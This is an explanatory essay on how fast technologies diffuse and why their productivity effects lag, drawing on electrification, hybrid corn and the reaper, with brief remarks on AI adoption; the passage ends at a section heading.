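# How Fast New Technologies Spread, and the Lag Between Invention and Economy-Wide Effects

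## What diffusion is and how the lag is measured

Diffusion is the process by which people and firms take up a new technology or replace an older one with it. Economists, historians and sociologists study it because an invention does little for living standards until many people use it, which often takes a long time. Steam engines, electric motors and computers were each in use for decades before productivity rose noticeably across whole economies. Hall (2004) surveys the field in *Innovation and Diffusion* and repeats the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg's 1976 remark that most inventions seem to spread slowly and at widely varying speeds.

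The "lag" is the time between a technology's appearance and its economic effect. People choose different events to mark its start and end, so estimates for electricity alone range from three years to more than ninety.

### Four stages, followed through the electric motor

Invention is the discovery of a new method. Innovation turns the method into a usable product. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use that product, and diffusion is the spread of its use, along with the changes it brings to how people work. Some writers also use "innovation" for later users' adaptations of a product, but Hall keeps the word for the first public use, which makes the stages easier to tell apart.

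The invention of the electric motor took about fifteen years. In 1821 Michael Faraday made a current-carrying wire circle a magnet, which proved the concept but had no use beyond parlour tricks, according to IEEE Spectrum's *200 Years Ago, Faraday Invented the Electric Motor*. Moritz Jacobi, a Prussian, finished a rotating motor that delivered about 15 watts in 1834, and by 1838 he had one that could push a boat with a dozen passengers along the river Neva. Thomas Davenport, an American blacksmith, took out the first US patent on a motor in 1837. No industry grew out of these motors. They ran on zinc batteries, and Doppelbauer, in *The invention of the electric motor 1800-1854*, cites an 1850 estimate that battery power cost 25 times as much as steam power even under the best conditions.

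Electric motors were not worth buying until generators could supply current. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in New York in 1882. Three years later Frank Sprague, a former Edison employee, introduced the first reliable and efficient direct-current motors of more than one horsepower (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*).

Adoption began at about the same time. A manufacturer probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, using one of the weak motors then on sale, and by late 1886 about 250 of Sprague's motors were running in American cities. Printers and textile and clothing makers were early buyers because they needed cleanliness and a steady speed. They changed little else in their factories. Devine describes a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, where one electric motor drove 1,200 looms through the same kind of shafts and belts that the steam engine had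 turned.

Diffusion took much longer. Around 1900, steam engines still supplied about 80 percent of the power capacity driving American factory machinery. Electricity became the main source by 1920 and reached about 78 percent of capacity in 1929.

The stages overlap. Factories had already been buying direct-current motors for several years when engineers built the first three-phase cage motor in 1889, which is now the most common type above one kilowatt. Hall considers such feedback normal, with people learning about a technology by using it in new settings and makers then improving it.

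In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the same four terms to AI and argue that its large economic effects will take decades. Narayanan gives examples in a set of slides of the same title, based on the essay: large language models are an invention, a code editor built on them is an innovation, and individuals who make simple apps with such tools are early adopters.

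### General-purpose technologies

Most inventions matter to one trade. A general-purpose technology matters to nearly all of them, and the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the usual definition in the 1990s. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, set out its three criteria:

1. The technology spreads to most sectors.
2. It keeps improving, so that its users' costs keep falling.
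3. It makes it easier to invent and produce other new products and processes.

Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, restated the definition in nearly the same terms.

Jovanovic and Rousseau then compared electricity and computers on these criteria. Electricity did better on the first, since manufacturing industries adopted it at about the same time, while some sectors made little use of computers until after 1985. Computers did far better on the second. Relative to consumer prices, they became about ten thousand times cheaper in four decades, while electricity became about ten times cheaper over the twentieth century. Computers also did better on the third, judging by the surge in patents after 1977.

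The criteria are loose, and Jovanovic and Rousseau concede that most technologies meet each of them to some degree. Richard Lipsey and colleagues used a rival four-part definition, which adds strong complementarities with other technologies, and arrived at a list running from the waterwheel to lasers and the internet. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, worried that the concept was being applied too widely, since history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions.

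The third criterion matters most for the study of lags. If much of a technology's value comes from what its users later invent with it, that value cannot arrive when the technology is first delivered. In spring 2026, Baily, Byrne and colleagues applied the three criteria to generative AI in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* and found "suggestive evidence" that it meets them.

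### How many users, and how much use

Economists call the number of people, firms or countries that use a technology the extensive margin, and how much each of them uses it the intensive margin. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*, Edison's first power station, on Pearl Street in New York, had 59 customers after a month in operation, who lit about 400 lamps between them. The extensive margin was therefore 59 customers, and the intensive margin was about seven lamps per customer.

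An "adoption rate" can mean the share of people who have used a technology or the share who use it daily, and the two can differ widely. Baily and colleagues cite a Gallup survey from the last quarter of 2025 in which 50 percent of American workers had used AI at work, but only 13 percent used it daily.

The distinction also affects the S-curve, or logistic curve, the best-known picture of diffusion, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The curve suits a count of users, which has a ceiling because each house can join the grid only once, but a connected household can go on adding lamps, irons and refrigerators for decades. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) used data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries and found that technologies did not follow a logistic path when measured at the intensive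 margin.

### Productivity

Output per hour of work, the simplest measure of productivity, can rise merely because a firm gives its workers more machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for this by measuring output per combined unit of labour and capital. Economists measure TFP growth as the part of output growth that additional labour and capital do not explain.

In American manufacturing, for example, output rose by 41 percent between 1909 and 1919, but hours of labour rose by 25 percent and capital by 71 percent, so TFP barely grew. Over the next ten years output rose by 64 percent, while hours fell by 5 percent and capital grew by only 8 percent, so nearly all of the increase in output came from TFP growth. Devine takes the index numbers behind these figures from the economist John Kendrick.

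TFP is calculated as a remainder, so the figure alone does not show what caused a rise. David and Wright attribute the surge of the 1920s partly to electrification and partly to a labour market that changed when mass immigration from Europe ended. A rise in productivity decades after a technology appears is therefore weaker evidence that the technology caused it than the timing alone suggests.

### Several lags, one technology

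"The lag" can mean the time from invention to first product. For the electric motor, it was 64 years from Faraday's motor to Sprague's, or 51 if counted from Jacobi's. For electric light, it was three years, from Edison's bulb of 1879 to the Pearl Street station, because Edison designed the bulb and its power system at almost the same time.

The adoption lag is the time from invention to first use in a particular country or firm. It can be short even where diffusion is slow. Edison had licensed power stations in Milan, Amsterdam, Brussels and St Petersburg by the end of 1883, four years after his light bulb, but the White House didn't get electric light until 1891.

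A third measure of the lag is the time from the first product until half of the potential users have it. Electricity took several decades to reach half of American homes. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay on the work of the economist Paul David, gives David's figure of 3 percent of residences with electric lighting at the turn of the century. Jovanovic and Rousseau put the share of households with a connection at nearly 70 percent in 1929, so households must have passed the halfway mark between those dates. For factories, the usual statistic is the share of horsepower that came from electric motors, which David and Wright put at just over 50 percent in 1919. Because this statistic measures horsepower rather than the number of factories, one large electrified mill counts as much as dozens of small workshops.

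The productivity lag is the time from a technology's first commercial use to a visible effect on economy-wide productivity. Jovanovic and Rousseau find that measures of American productivity began to rise only after 1915. David and Wright date the acceleration in manufacturing to 1919. Total factor productivity there had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5 percent a year until 1929.

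The starting date is as disputable as the end date. For electricity, Jovanovic and Rousseau consider 1879 and 1882 but choose 1894, when they estimate by interpolation that it supplied 1 percent of the horsepower in the median industry. They do not insist that 1 percent is the right threshold, but they can apply the same rule to computers. It gives a starting date of 1971, almost two decades after a mainframe predicted the winner of the 1952 presidential election.

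| What the clock measures | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention to first product, motors | Faraday's wire, 1821 | Sprague's motors, 1885 | 64 |
| Invention to first product, lighting | Edison's bulb, 1879 | Pearl Street, 1882 | 3 |
| First factory use to half of factory horsepower | 1883 | 1919 | 36 |
| First power station to half of homes | 1882 | Before 1929 | Under 47 |
| First power station to rising productivity | 1882 | After 1915 | At least 33 |
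| One percent of horsepower in the median industry to rising productivity | 1894 | After 1915 | At least 21 |
| Invention of the motor to rising productivity | 1821 | After 1915 | At least 94 |

None of these figures is wrong, but comparing technologies means little unless the lag for each is measured from the same kind of event. Measuring electricity's spread from Faraday's work and AI's from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 makes AI look much faster, but much of the difference comes from the choice of dates.

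### What adoption takes

Five kinds of work must happen before a usable product makes the economy more productive: learning, deciding, reorganising, building and delivering equipment, and winning approval and trust.

Electrification needed people who knew how to install and maintain electrical systems. The Census Bureau estimates that the United States had about 1,200 electricians in 1880; census takers counted 50,717 in 1900 and 212,964 in 1920. Users also have to learn, and Jovanovic and Rousseau suspect that the effort of learning was the main barrier to adopting the home computer.

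Hall points out that potential users choose whether to adopt a technology now or later. They often decide to wait, which may be sensible. An engineer who compared costs in 1891 found that electricity was usually cheaper than steam for small amounts of power, but that large plants still did better with steam engines, so an owner with a large engine in good condition had little reason to switch quickly.

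Reorganising means changing the work to suit the technology, as manufacturers did when they laid out new single-storey plants around electric motors. The equipment also has to be built and delivered. Edison installed six 27-ton dynamos and nearly 100,000 feet of underground copper wire to serve one square mile of Manhattan, and rural areas were even harder to reach.

The spread of a technology can depend on government approval and users' trust. David and Wright note that electric utilities could build large regional networks only after political changes had freed them from most regulation by individual towns. President Benjamin Harrison and his wife were so nervous about the new electric lights in the White House that they had the staff work the switches.

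These steps can overlap, so the total time can be shorter than the sum of their durations. Suppose a mill owner spends a year deciding, then orders generators that take three years to arrive and trains the workforce for two years in the meantime. The whole change takes four years. Halving the decision time would save six months, but halving the training time would save nothing because the generators are the bottleneck.

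The same reasoning applies to AI, except that AI can also do some of the work of adoption. Software already chooses or plans actions that people used to decide, from restocking shelves to parts of software engineering, and it could come to choose suppliers or redesign a firm's workflows. If software made more of these decisions over a period of years, which of the five steps would shorten, and how long would the others take?

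## Models of why adoption takes time

Economists have built models to explain why one farm or factory starts adopting a technology twenty years after another. Learning, deciding, reorganising, building and winning approval all take time, but they do not explain this difference in starting dates. Most of the models rest on one of four reasons for delay. People may not know enough about the technology, it may not yet be profitable for them, they may do better by waiting for an improved version, or they may need another product that nobody has made yet.

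### News that spreads by contact

The best-known data on diffusion concern hybrid corn, which breeders produce by crossing inbred lines. Iowa farmers planted it on 6 percent of their corn acreage in 1935 and 90 percent in 1940. Southern farmers started later and adopted it more slowly. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted a logistic curve to the figures for each of 31 states, summarizing each state's adoption by its starting date, speed and ceiling.

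Griliches traced the starting dates to the seed companies. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each climate and soil, and companies went first to places with dense corn acreage, where selling was cheap. In the Corn Belt their salesmen called on farmers one by one, which would have cost too much among the small, scattered corn fields of the South. Georgia reached the starting mark, 10 percent of its eventual ceiling, about twelve years after Iowa. Griliches thought it made no sense to blame southern farmers for the delay, since they had no satisfactory hybrids to buy before the mid-1940s. He linked the speed of adoption and its ceiling in each area to how much farmers gained by switching.

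He used the logistic curve only as a "summary device", however, and gave no detailed theory of why farmers in one state did not all switch in the same year. In *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, Mansfield (1961) proposed one and tested it on twelve innovations in four industries. He assumed that the share of remaining firms that adopt in a given period depends on how many firms have already adopted, how profitable the innovation is and how much it costs. *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation* (Metcalfe, 2005) reports that on average it took five to ten years for half the firms in an industry to start using an important innovation. Profitability and cost accounted for about nine tenths of the differences in how fast innovations spread.

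David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, restates Mansfield's reasoning as a model of contagion. Let D be the share of potential users who have adopted. If people meet at random, the chance that a meeting brings together an adopter and a non-adopter is proportional to D(1 − D). Let b stand for how often such meetings happen and how often they persuade. Then adoption grows at the rate

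dD/dt = bD(1 − D).

Growth is slow at first because few people can pass on the news, and slow at the end because few are left to hear it. It is fastest at D = ½, when b/4 of the population adopts each year. The equation also implies that the odds of adoption, D/(1 − D), grow at the constant rate b, so that

ln(D/(1 − D)) = a + bt, or D = 1/(1 + e^−(a + bt)),

where t is time in years and a sets the starting date. This is the logistic curve. At 10 percent adoption the odds are 1/9 and at 90 percent they are 9, which is 81 times as high. The climb from 10 to 90 percent therefore takes ln(81)/b years, or about 4.4/b. At b = 0.15 that is 29 years, and at b = 0.30 it is 15. Griliches's estimate for Iowa was b = 1.02, which gives a little over four years. For Tennessee it was 0.34, which gives thirteen years to cover the same stretch of a lower ceiling.

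Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, allowed for people who buy without imitating anyone. *The Bass Model*, a teaching note on marketing, writes the likelihood that a person who has not yet bought will do so as p + qD, where p measures outside influences such as advertising, q measures imitation, and D is adoption so far. The result is the logistic curve when p is zero. Without imitation (q = 0), sales are highest on the first day and there is no S-curve. Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables and found that it predicted the size and date of the sales peak well.

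Hybrid corn is a doubtful example of a technology spreading by word of mouth among farmers. *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests* (Sutch 2008) re-examines field trials in which Iowa farmers grew hybrid and ordinary corn side by side. Hybrids yielded at least 1 percent more in all but two of 166 comparisons, but Sutch argues that a higher yield did not clearly mean a higher profit as late as 1936. He credits the early purchases to a campaign by the Department of Agriculture under Henry Wallace, who had founded the largest hybrid seed company and still held a stake in it. In his account, adoption was later helped by the droughts of 1934 and 1936, which one hybrid survived conspicuously well, and then by better varieties. In Bass's terms, this implies a large p, the influence on adoption from sources other than earlier adopters, at the start. The product also kept changing, whereas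 Griliches and Mansfield treated an innovation as superior from the day it appeared.

### Users who differ

David began from the opposite assumption. In his model everyone knows about the technology and calculates correctly, but it does not pay for everyone.

His example was the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain. Obed Hussey patented one in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick another in 1834, yet McCormick's family sold only 29 in 1843 (Rhodes 2016, *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper*). Farmers did not buy reapers in large numbers until the mid-1850s. By 1859 the McCormicks were selling more than 5,000 a year.

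A reaper cost the same whether its owner had ten acres of grain or a hundred, but the wages it saved rose with every acre. If a reaper costs $30 a year to own and saves 65 cents an acre, it pays for itself on farms with more than about 46 acres of grain. If harvest wages rise until it saves a dollar an acre, the threshold drops to 30 acres. Farmers with between 30 and 46 acres of grain then have reason to buy one, even though nobody has learned anything new.

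David argued that something like this happened in the Midwest, where railway building drove up wages while farms were growing. *Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah*, an unsigned study that takes its figures from later articles about his work, puts his threshold at 46 acres in the early 1850s, 21 acres more than the average farm had in grain. Over the next four years the gap shrank to 5 acres.

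Adoption follows an S-curve if most farms are medium-sized, because the falling threshold reaches the few very large farms first, then the many medium-sized ones, and finally the few very small ones. David showed that the curve is exactly logistic if farm sizes follow a particular bell-like distribution (the log-logistic) and the threshold falls at a constant rate λ. In that case b = γλ, where γ is larger the more similar the farms are in size. In one of his simulations, γ is 0.5 and λ is 0.30, so b is 0.15 and adoption takes 29 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent. With the same machine at the same price, halving the spread of farm sizes would double γ and cut that time to 15 years.

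The historian Alan Olmstead challenged the reaper study in the 1970s, arguing that farmers shared machines and that the clumsy reaper of the 1830s was a different product from the one that sold in the 1850s. In his sample of McCormick's sales records, a quarter of the reapers sold had two owners. In *Beyond the Threshold* (1995), Olmstead and Rhode found a surprising number of small farmers among the early buyers, and local markets in which farmers hired out their reapers.

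David's model predicted the spread of reapers better in Ontario, where Pomfret (1974), in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, used the whole distribution of farm sizes instead of the average. His predictions followed the actual spread, and he found no evidence that farmers' sharing of reapers invalidated the model. But he agreed with Olmstead that improvements in the reaper's design were important. He found that they explained more of the spread than changes in farm size, which in turn explained more than wages and prices.

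Even where farmers shared machines, there was still a threshold, but it applied to the total acreage that one machine could cut in a season, so the size of a single farm was a poor guide to who would buy. The same may hold wherever users can rent a costly technology by the hour.

### Waiting for something better

A firm that could profit from a machine today may profit more by buying it next year. David and Olsen worked out in 1984 that a firm should buy when the yearly gain from using the machine equals the interest on its price plus the amount the price will fall over the next year.

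Rapid improvement in a technology can delay its adoption by making it worthwhile to wait for a lower price. Suppose a machine costs $100,000, never wears out and would save a firm $15,000 a year, and the interest rate is 5 percent. If the price is stable, a year's delay saves $5,000 in interest and forgoes $15,000, so the firm should buy at once. If the price is falling by 20 percent a year, a year's delay saves $5,000 in interest and $20,000 on the price, so the firm should wait. It buys when the price reaches $60,000, a little over two years later.

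Falling prices can have the opposite effect on another firm. A firm that would save only $4,000 a year would never buy at a stable price of $100,000, because the interest alone would cost more than that. If the price falls by 20 percent a year, the firm buys after about eight years, at $16,000. Fast progress therefore delays purchases by users who could already profit, but it also makes the technology profitable for more users. Early in a technology's life, the delay can outweigh the gain in users, and a slowdown in progress may even set off a burst of buying.

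Buyers decide whether to wait based on the improvement they expect. A firm that wrongly expects prices to collapse will wait just as long as one that is right, at least until it notices its mistake. David points out that hybrid corn largely avoided this problem because seed companies developed it region by region, so an Iowa farmer had nothing to gain by waiting for a variety bred for Alabama.

Firms also have a reason to wait when their old equipment still works. Suppose that, for each bolt of cloth, an old loom costs $8 to run, and a new one costs $6 to run plus $3 for the machine. A mill with a working old loom should keep it, because $8 is less than $9. A new mill would have to pay $3 for either machine, so it should choose the new one, which costs less to run. How fast the new loom spreads then depends on how fast old looms wear out and the industry expands. Farmers with healthy horses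 faced much the same choice over tractors.

The evidence on whether old equipment slows adoption is mixed. Mansfield tested whether innovations spread more slowly when they replaced durable equipment, and whether they spread faster in growing industries. According to Metcalfe, neither factor improved his explanation of why some innovations spread faster than others. But Mansfield's sample of twelve innovations was too small to rule out such effects, and his later study of 30 American railways suggests that old equipment does slow adoption. More than 70 percent of the railways took over eight years to complete the change from steam to diesel locomotives, and a tenth took more than 14. Ignorance of diesels can hardly explain the delay, since the railways were already running some. A more likely reason is that their steam engines still worked, although Mansfield's figures do not prove this.

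### Waiting for each other

In the examples so far, the technology was useful on its own. A computer, however, is of little use without software, and firms write little software for a computer that few people own. Suppose a chip maker and a software firm can each spend $10 million on a new product. If both invest, each brings in $15 million and gains $5 million. A firm that invests alone brings in only $4 million and loses $6 million, so neither wants to go first.

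Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, who gave the usual definition of a general-purpose technology, published the standard model of this problem in 1995. In it, the maker of the technology decides how good to make it, and firms in each industry that uses it decide how much to spend on inventing applications. A better technology makes applications more valuable, and more applications give the maker more reason to improve the technology. But each firm pays the full cost of its own inventions and receives only part of the gain, so they all invest too little and too late. Even industries that never deal with each other are interdependent. If hospitals find new uses for a computer chip, the chip maker has more reason to improve it, and banks that use the chip benefit too.

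A firm may therefore buy the technology early and wait years for the applications that make it profitable. *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2010) includes a similar cost in a model of economic growth. Producers in the model pay once to bring a new production method into a country and again for each application they develop.

Hybrid corn is an example of a technology that depended on others. According to Sutch, the new hybrids needed synthetic nitrogen fertiliser to reach their potential. Farmers could also plant them closer together than ordinary corn, but this left no room for a horse to walk between the rows, so they needed tractors as well. Sutch calls seed, fertiliser and tractors "a necessary triad" and concludes that nobody can separate their contributions to the rise in yields. David adds that farmers needed wells, weed control and enough cash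 to buy seed again after a failed harvest. Griliches, by contrast, had assumed that hybrid seed required no large extra investment.

The deadlock can also arise between buyers and makers of a single machine. In David and Olsen's model, manufacturers learn to make the machine more cheaply only by making more of it, and firms buy more only as it gets cheaper. Adoption can stop before it reaches all potential users, or never start, even if it would continue by itself above a certain level. A subsidy or a large early order could then raise adoption to that level, which information could not do.

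### Reading an S-curve

Different models of adoption can fit the same data equally well. Suppose a technology has spread along a logistic curve with b = 0.15. News passed from users to non-users could have produced this curve by converting the remaining non-users at that rate. So could an adoption threshold that fell by 26 percent a year across a widely varied population, or by 14 percent a year across a more uniform one. David also derives the curve from population genetics, with lower-cost firms earning more, investing more and gradually displacing the rest without any firm changing its mind.

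The explanations imply different remedies. A publicity campaign can help farmers who have not heard of the reaper, but not those who already know their farms are too small for one. The explanations also differ in how they interpret b. In the threshold model, b depends only on how fast the threshold falls and how much users differ, so a high b does not prove that a technology is very profitable, as Griliches and Mansfield had assumed. David suspected that Mansfield's results reflected firm size, because they came mainly from innovations that required expensive equipment.

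Combining data from different populations can also mislead. If every state adopts quickly but the states start years apart, the national curve rises slowly, and someone who sees only the national figures will wrongly conclude that farmers were hesitant. The ceiling on adoption may also move as the technology improves. Metcalfe notes that even a logistic process then need not produce a logistic curve.

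When Griliches tried to explain year-to-year changes in planting using the prices of corn and seed, the upward trend was so strong that it left nothing for prices to explain. He later wrote that he had not been entirely happy with a curve in which adoption depends only on the passage of time.

To tell the explanations apart, a researcher needs to know who adopted, in what order and what changed just before they did.

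| Reason for delay | Likely first adopters | What would speed adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of news | People in touch with earlier users | Advertising and demonstrations |
| Fixed cost | Users with the most work for the machine | Cheaper machines, higher wages, sharing |
| Expected improvement or working old equipment | New firms, and owners of worn-out equipment | Slower expected price falls, faster growth of the industry |
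| Missing complements | Users who can make their own | Large early orders, agreed standards |

### From adoption to growth

The logistic curve also gives a rough link between the speed of diffusion and economic growth. Suppose that each user's productivity rises by a proportion g on adoption. When a share D has adopted, average productivity is about gD above its starting level and rises by g × dD/dt = gbD(1 − D) a year. This annual increase is greatest at half adoption, when it equals gb/4.

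| Speed b | Years from 10% to 90% | Peak yearly contribution if g = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 29 | 0.75 points |
| 0.30 | 15 | 1.5 points |

Doubling the speed of diffusion doubles the peak annual gain in productivity and halves the time over which the total gain arrives. Productivity ends up 20 percent higher either way. The figures in the table are percentages of the starting level. Productivity has already risen by a tenth by the midpoint, so the measured growth rates are slightly lower, at about 0.7 and 1.4 percent a year.

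Early on, even rapid growth in the number of users adds little to productivity. When adoption doubles from 1 to 2 percent, average productivity rises by only 0.2 percent. The contribution to productivity growth peaks about 31 years after adoption reaches 1 percent if b = 0.15, and about 15 years after if b = 0.30. An ordinary S-curve with a low b is therefore enough to produce a productivity lag of decades, without any mistake or special obstacle.

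The formula assumes that every user gains equally and at once. If those with the most to gain adopt first, as in David's threshold model, more of the benefit comes early. Learning and missing complements delay the benefit. In David's simulations, where the new technique improves as more firms use it, growth in output per worker peaks after the midpoint of adoption, and growth in total factor productivity peaks later still. The formula also covers only the extensive margin (how many users adopt), because Comin and colleagues found that the intensive margin (how much each adopter uses the technology) does not follow a logistic curve.

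Once everyone has adopted a technology, its diffusion stops adding to growth. David compares diffusion to "a fire that consumes its own fuel". Any further growth has to come from new inventions or from improvements to the old one.

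## Case study of the electrification of American factories

The electrification of American factories is economists' usual example of a technology that took decades to bring economic benefits. David (1989), in *Computer And Dynamo*, used it to argue for patience with computers, whose effect on productivity was still hard to see. The case also shows what owners, engineers and machine builders were doing during the delay, which the models of diffusion leave out.

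David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, measures the spread of electric power from 1881, when he says Edison introduced the central power station. At the end of the 1880s, electric motors supplied well under half of 1 percent of the horsepower in American manufacturing. Their share of the power that drove machinery was still below 5 percent in 1899. It reached 11 percent in 1904, 25 percent in 1909 and a little over half in 1919, nearly four decades after 1881.

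### Shafts and belts

A typical factory of 1880 had one steam engine or water wheel for all its machines. It turned iron or steel line shafts, usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Belts ran from the line shafts to shorter countershafts, and then down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts.

Devine lists the drawbacks of driving machines with shafts and belts. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even when few machines were running, and turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. A broken shaft could stop a whole room. Fire could spread through the holes that let belts pass between floors. Machine operators had to align the belts and fill the oilers that dripped onto the shafts, and a large plant could have thousands of oilers.

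The first factories to use electric motors, such as the Taftville mill, kept all of this and replaced only the engine, so their mechanics had little to learn apart from the motor. The main gain was that a mill could now draw power from a waterfall some distance away or put its boilers wherever coal was easy to deliver. Most manufacturers had given up this arrangement by the end of the First World War, but a shoe factory in Maine kept it until 1962.

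### One motor for each group of machines

In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding pointed out that manufacturers were using electricity to bring power to the factory but not to distribute it inside. He proposed grouping the machines and giving each group its own motor and a short line shaft. General Electric did this at its works in Schenectady, New York, where 43 motors turned about a mile of shafting, or some 120 feet each.

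The company's salesmen then took the idea to customers. A new textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, asked for bids in 1893, and two manufacturers offered large motors to turn its line shafts. General Electric's salesman, S. B. Paine, proposed seventeen smaller motors, which would hang from the ceiling and take up no floor space. They ran on alternating current and did not spark, an advantage in air full of lint. His bid was the most expensive, but the owners accepted it.

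Group drive required factories to divide the shafting into shorter sections and rearrange the floor plan. Engineers had to identify machines that ran at similar speeds and under steady loads, because those made the most efficient groups. Managers could then bring related operations together in one department. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to power with belts from a central shaft.

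Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of the finished product, so the saving was less than 1 percent of total cost. Other benefits mattered at least as much. One department could work overtime while the rest of the plant was shut down, and a breakdown stopped only one group of machines. Many owners also paid less for fire insurance once they no longer needed holes for belts in their walls and floors.

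### One motor for each machine

The next step was to remove the shafts and mount a motor on each machine. Most engineers of the 1890s advised against this "unit drive" for all but the largest machines because it often required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive. The machines in a group rarely all need full power at once, so a shared motor can be sized for their average load plus a margin, while an individual motor must handle its machine's peak load. Owners recovered part of the expense because a roof that carried no shafting could be lighter, but the equipment usually still cost somewhat more than group drive.

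Lower running costs roughly made up the difference, but they gave manufacturers little reason to rebuild a factory, because driving the machinery accounted for only about a twentieth of production costs. Manufacturers who chose unit drive did so mainly to produce more. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised their reports in 1901 and found that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power. These reports came from early enthusiasts at engineering meetings, so the average factory probably gained less.

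The extra output came from changes in how factories arranged and did their work around the motors. Machines could stand in the order the product needed them, so workers carried materials shorter distances. Overhead cranes could travel where shafts had blocked their way, which mattered because getting a heavy piece into and out of a machine often took longer than cutting it. Workers could also take portable tools to a large workpiece. Machines ran at a steadier speed because there were no belts to slip, and the rooms were brighter and cleaner. A growing firm could add a building without rehanging its shafts. One historian of the Scovill Manufacturing Company in Connecticut considers this ease of expansion the main reason the company switched.

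Unit drive required new machines as well as new floor plans. In 1901 toolmakers still built most machine tools to run from belts. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 percent of their models to electric motors, but the engineer F. B. Duncan wanted them to redesign the tools completely around the motor. A 1928 textbook described building motors into machine tools as only a trend.

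Motors also had to suit the machines they drove. Alternating-current motors were cheaper, lighter and simpler than direct-current ones, but varying their speed impaired their performance. They became more useful as manufacturers bought specialised machines that needed only a narrow range of speeds. Devine cannot tell whether the motors encouraged this specialisation or resulted from it. A factory owner in 1900 could not yet get the full benefit of electric motors, because other firms had yet to design much of the equipment.

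Nobody collected comprehensive statistics on which factories used which system. Devine infers from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of electric utilities that unit drive became the most common system only after the First World War. In 1926, F. H. Penney of General Electric still recommended group drive for many uses, although he thought most new installations used individual motors.

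### The surge of the 1920s

Total factor productivity in American manufacturing barely grew between 1909 and 1919, then surged over the next ten years. Electric motors' share of factory power rose by about 28 percentage points in the first decade and 25 in the second. The spread of motors alone cannot explain this timing, because if a motor had raised productivity as soon as a factory installed it, productivity should have grown at least as much in the first decade as in the second.

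David's explanation is that manufacturers began to use motors differently. He distinguished the machines that supplied a factory's power from the "secondary" motors that drove its tools and machinery, and used the spread of secondary motors as a proxy for unit drive. Comparing industries, he found that the shift to these motors was strongly associated with the rise in TFP growth in the 1920s.

In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts (2001) uses a regression by David and Wright to estimate the effect of unit drive, in which each machine has its own electric motor. The regression implies that unit drive added 2.4 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth in manufacturing in the 1920s, about half of the acceleration since 1899–1919. Because manufacturing made up roughly 30 percent of the economy, this added about 0.7 points a year to growth in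 the whole economy. Excluding this effect, Crafts estimates that electricity added only about 0.3 points a year, through investment in electrical equipment and greater efficiency in making that equipment and generating power.

The surge was also unusually broad. David and Wright report that TFP growth sped up in 13 of 14 major groups of manufacturing industries, and that the exception, transport equipment, had already grown exceptionally fast in the previous decade. They borrow the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between growth that rises everywhere, like dough with yeast, and growth that pops up in scattered places, like mushrooms. Growth in the 1920s looked like the first kind, as one would expect if a general-purpose technology was at work.

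Capital per unit of output rose in all 17 major industry groups between 1899 and 1909, but fell in 15 of them in the 1920s. The productivity of capital rose more in industries that had electrified more of their power. Unit drive could have caused this, since it eliminated shafting and heavy buildings and kept machines running for more of the day.

Still, a comparison between industries cannot easily separate the effect of motors from the effects of other changes made at the same time. A firm that built a plant in 1925 might install individual motors, an assembly line of the kind Ford had publicised and mechanical equipment for moving materials. The regression's estimate for motors may therefore include the effects of the other two. The estimate could also be too low, because a benefit that every industry shared equally would not show up as a difference between them.

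The strongest challenge comes from *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017), which estimated productivity for 38 sectors covering about 80 percent of the private economy. Earlier researchers had used John Kendrick's figures, which covered about half. The new estimates also account for rising education within each occupation, which raises measured growth in labour quality between 1899 and 1941 from Kendrick's 0.3 percent a year to 0.8 percent. This lowers TFP growth from 1.7 percent a year to 1.3 percent, because some of the growth previously credited to better technology or organisation came from better schooling.

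Bakker and colleagues ran a regression similar to David's and rejected the claim that spillovers from electricity, meaning gains in the industries that used it, had driven growth in total factor productivity (TFP). They estimate that four groups of "great inventions", including electricity, accounted for just under 40 percent of TFP growth between 1899 and 1941. With spillovers included, the share could have reached 55 percent in the 1930s. Construction, farming and food processing sometimes contributed substantially. They attribute the growth mainly to an American economy in which better firms readily displaced worse ones.

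Crafts worked on both estimates, so the later one carries some weight as a revision of the earlier. It suggests that half is a high estimate of electricity's contribution to the acceleration in manufacturing. But it still gives electricity some role, and its main shares cover the whole private economy over four decades, whereas David was explaining one decade in manufacturing.

### Why the reorganisation took so long

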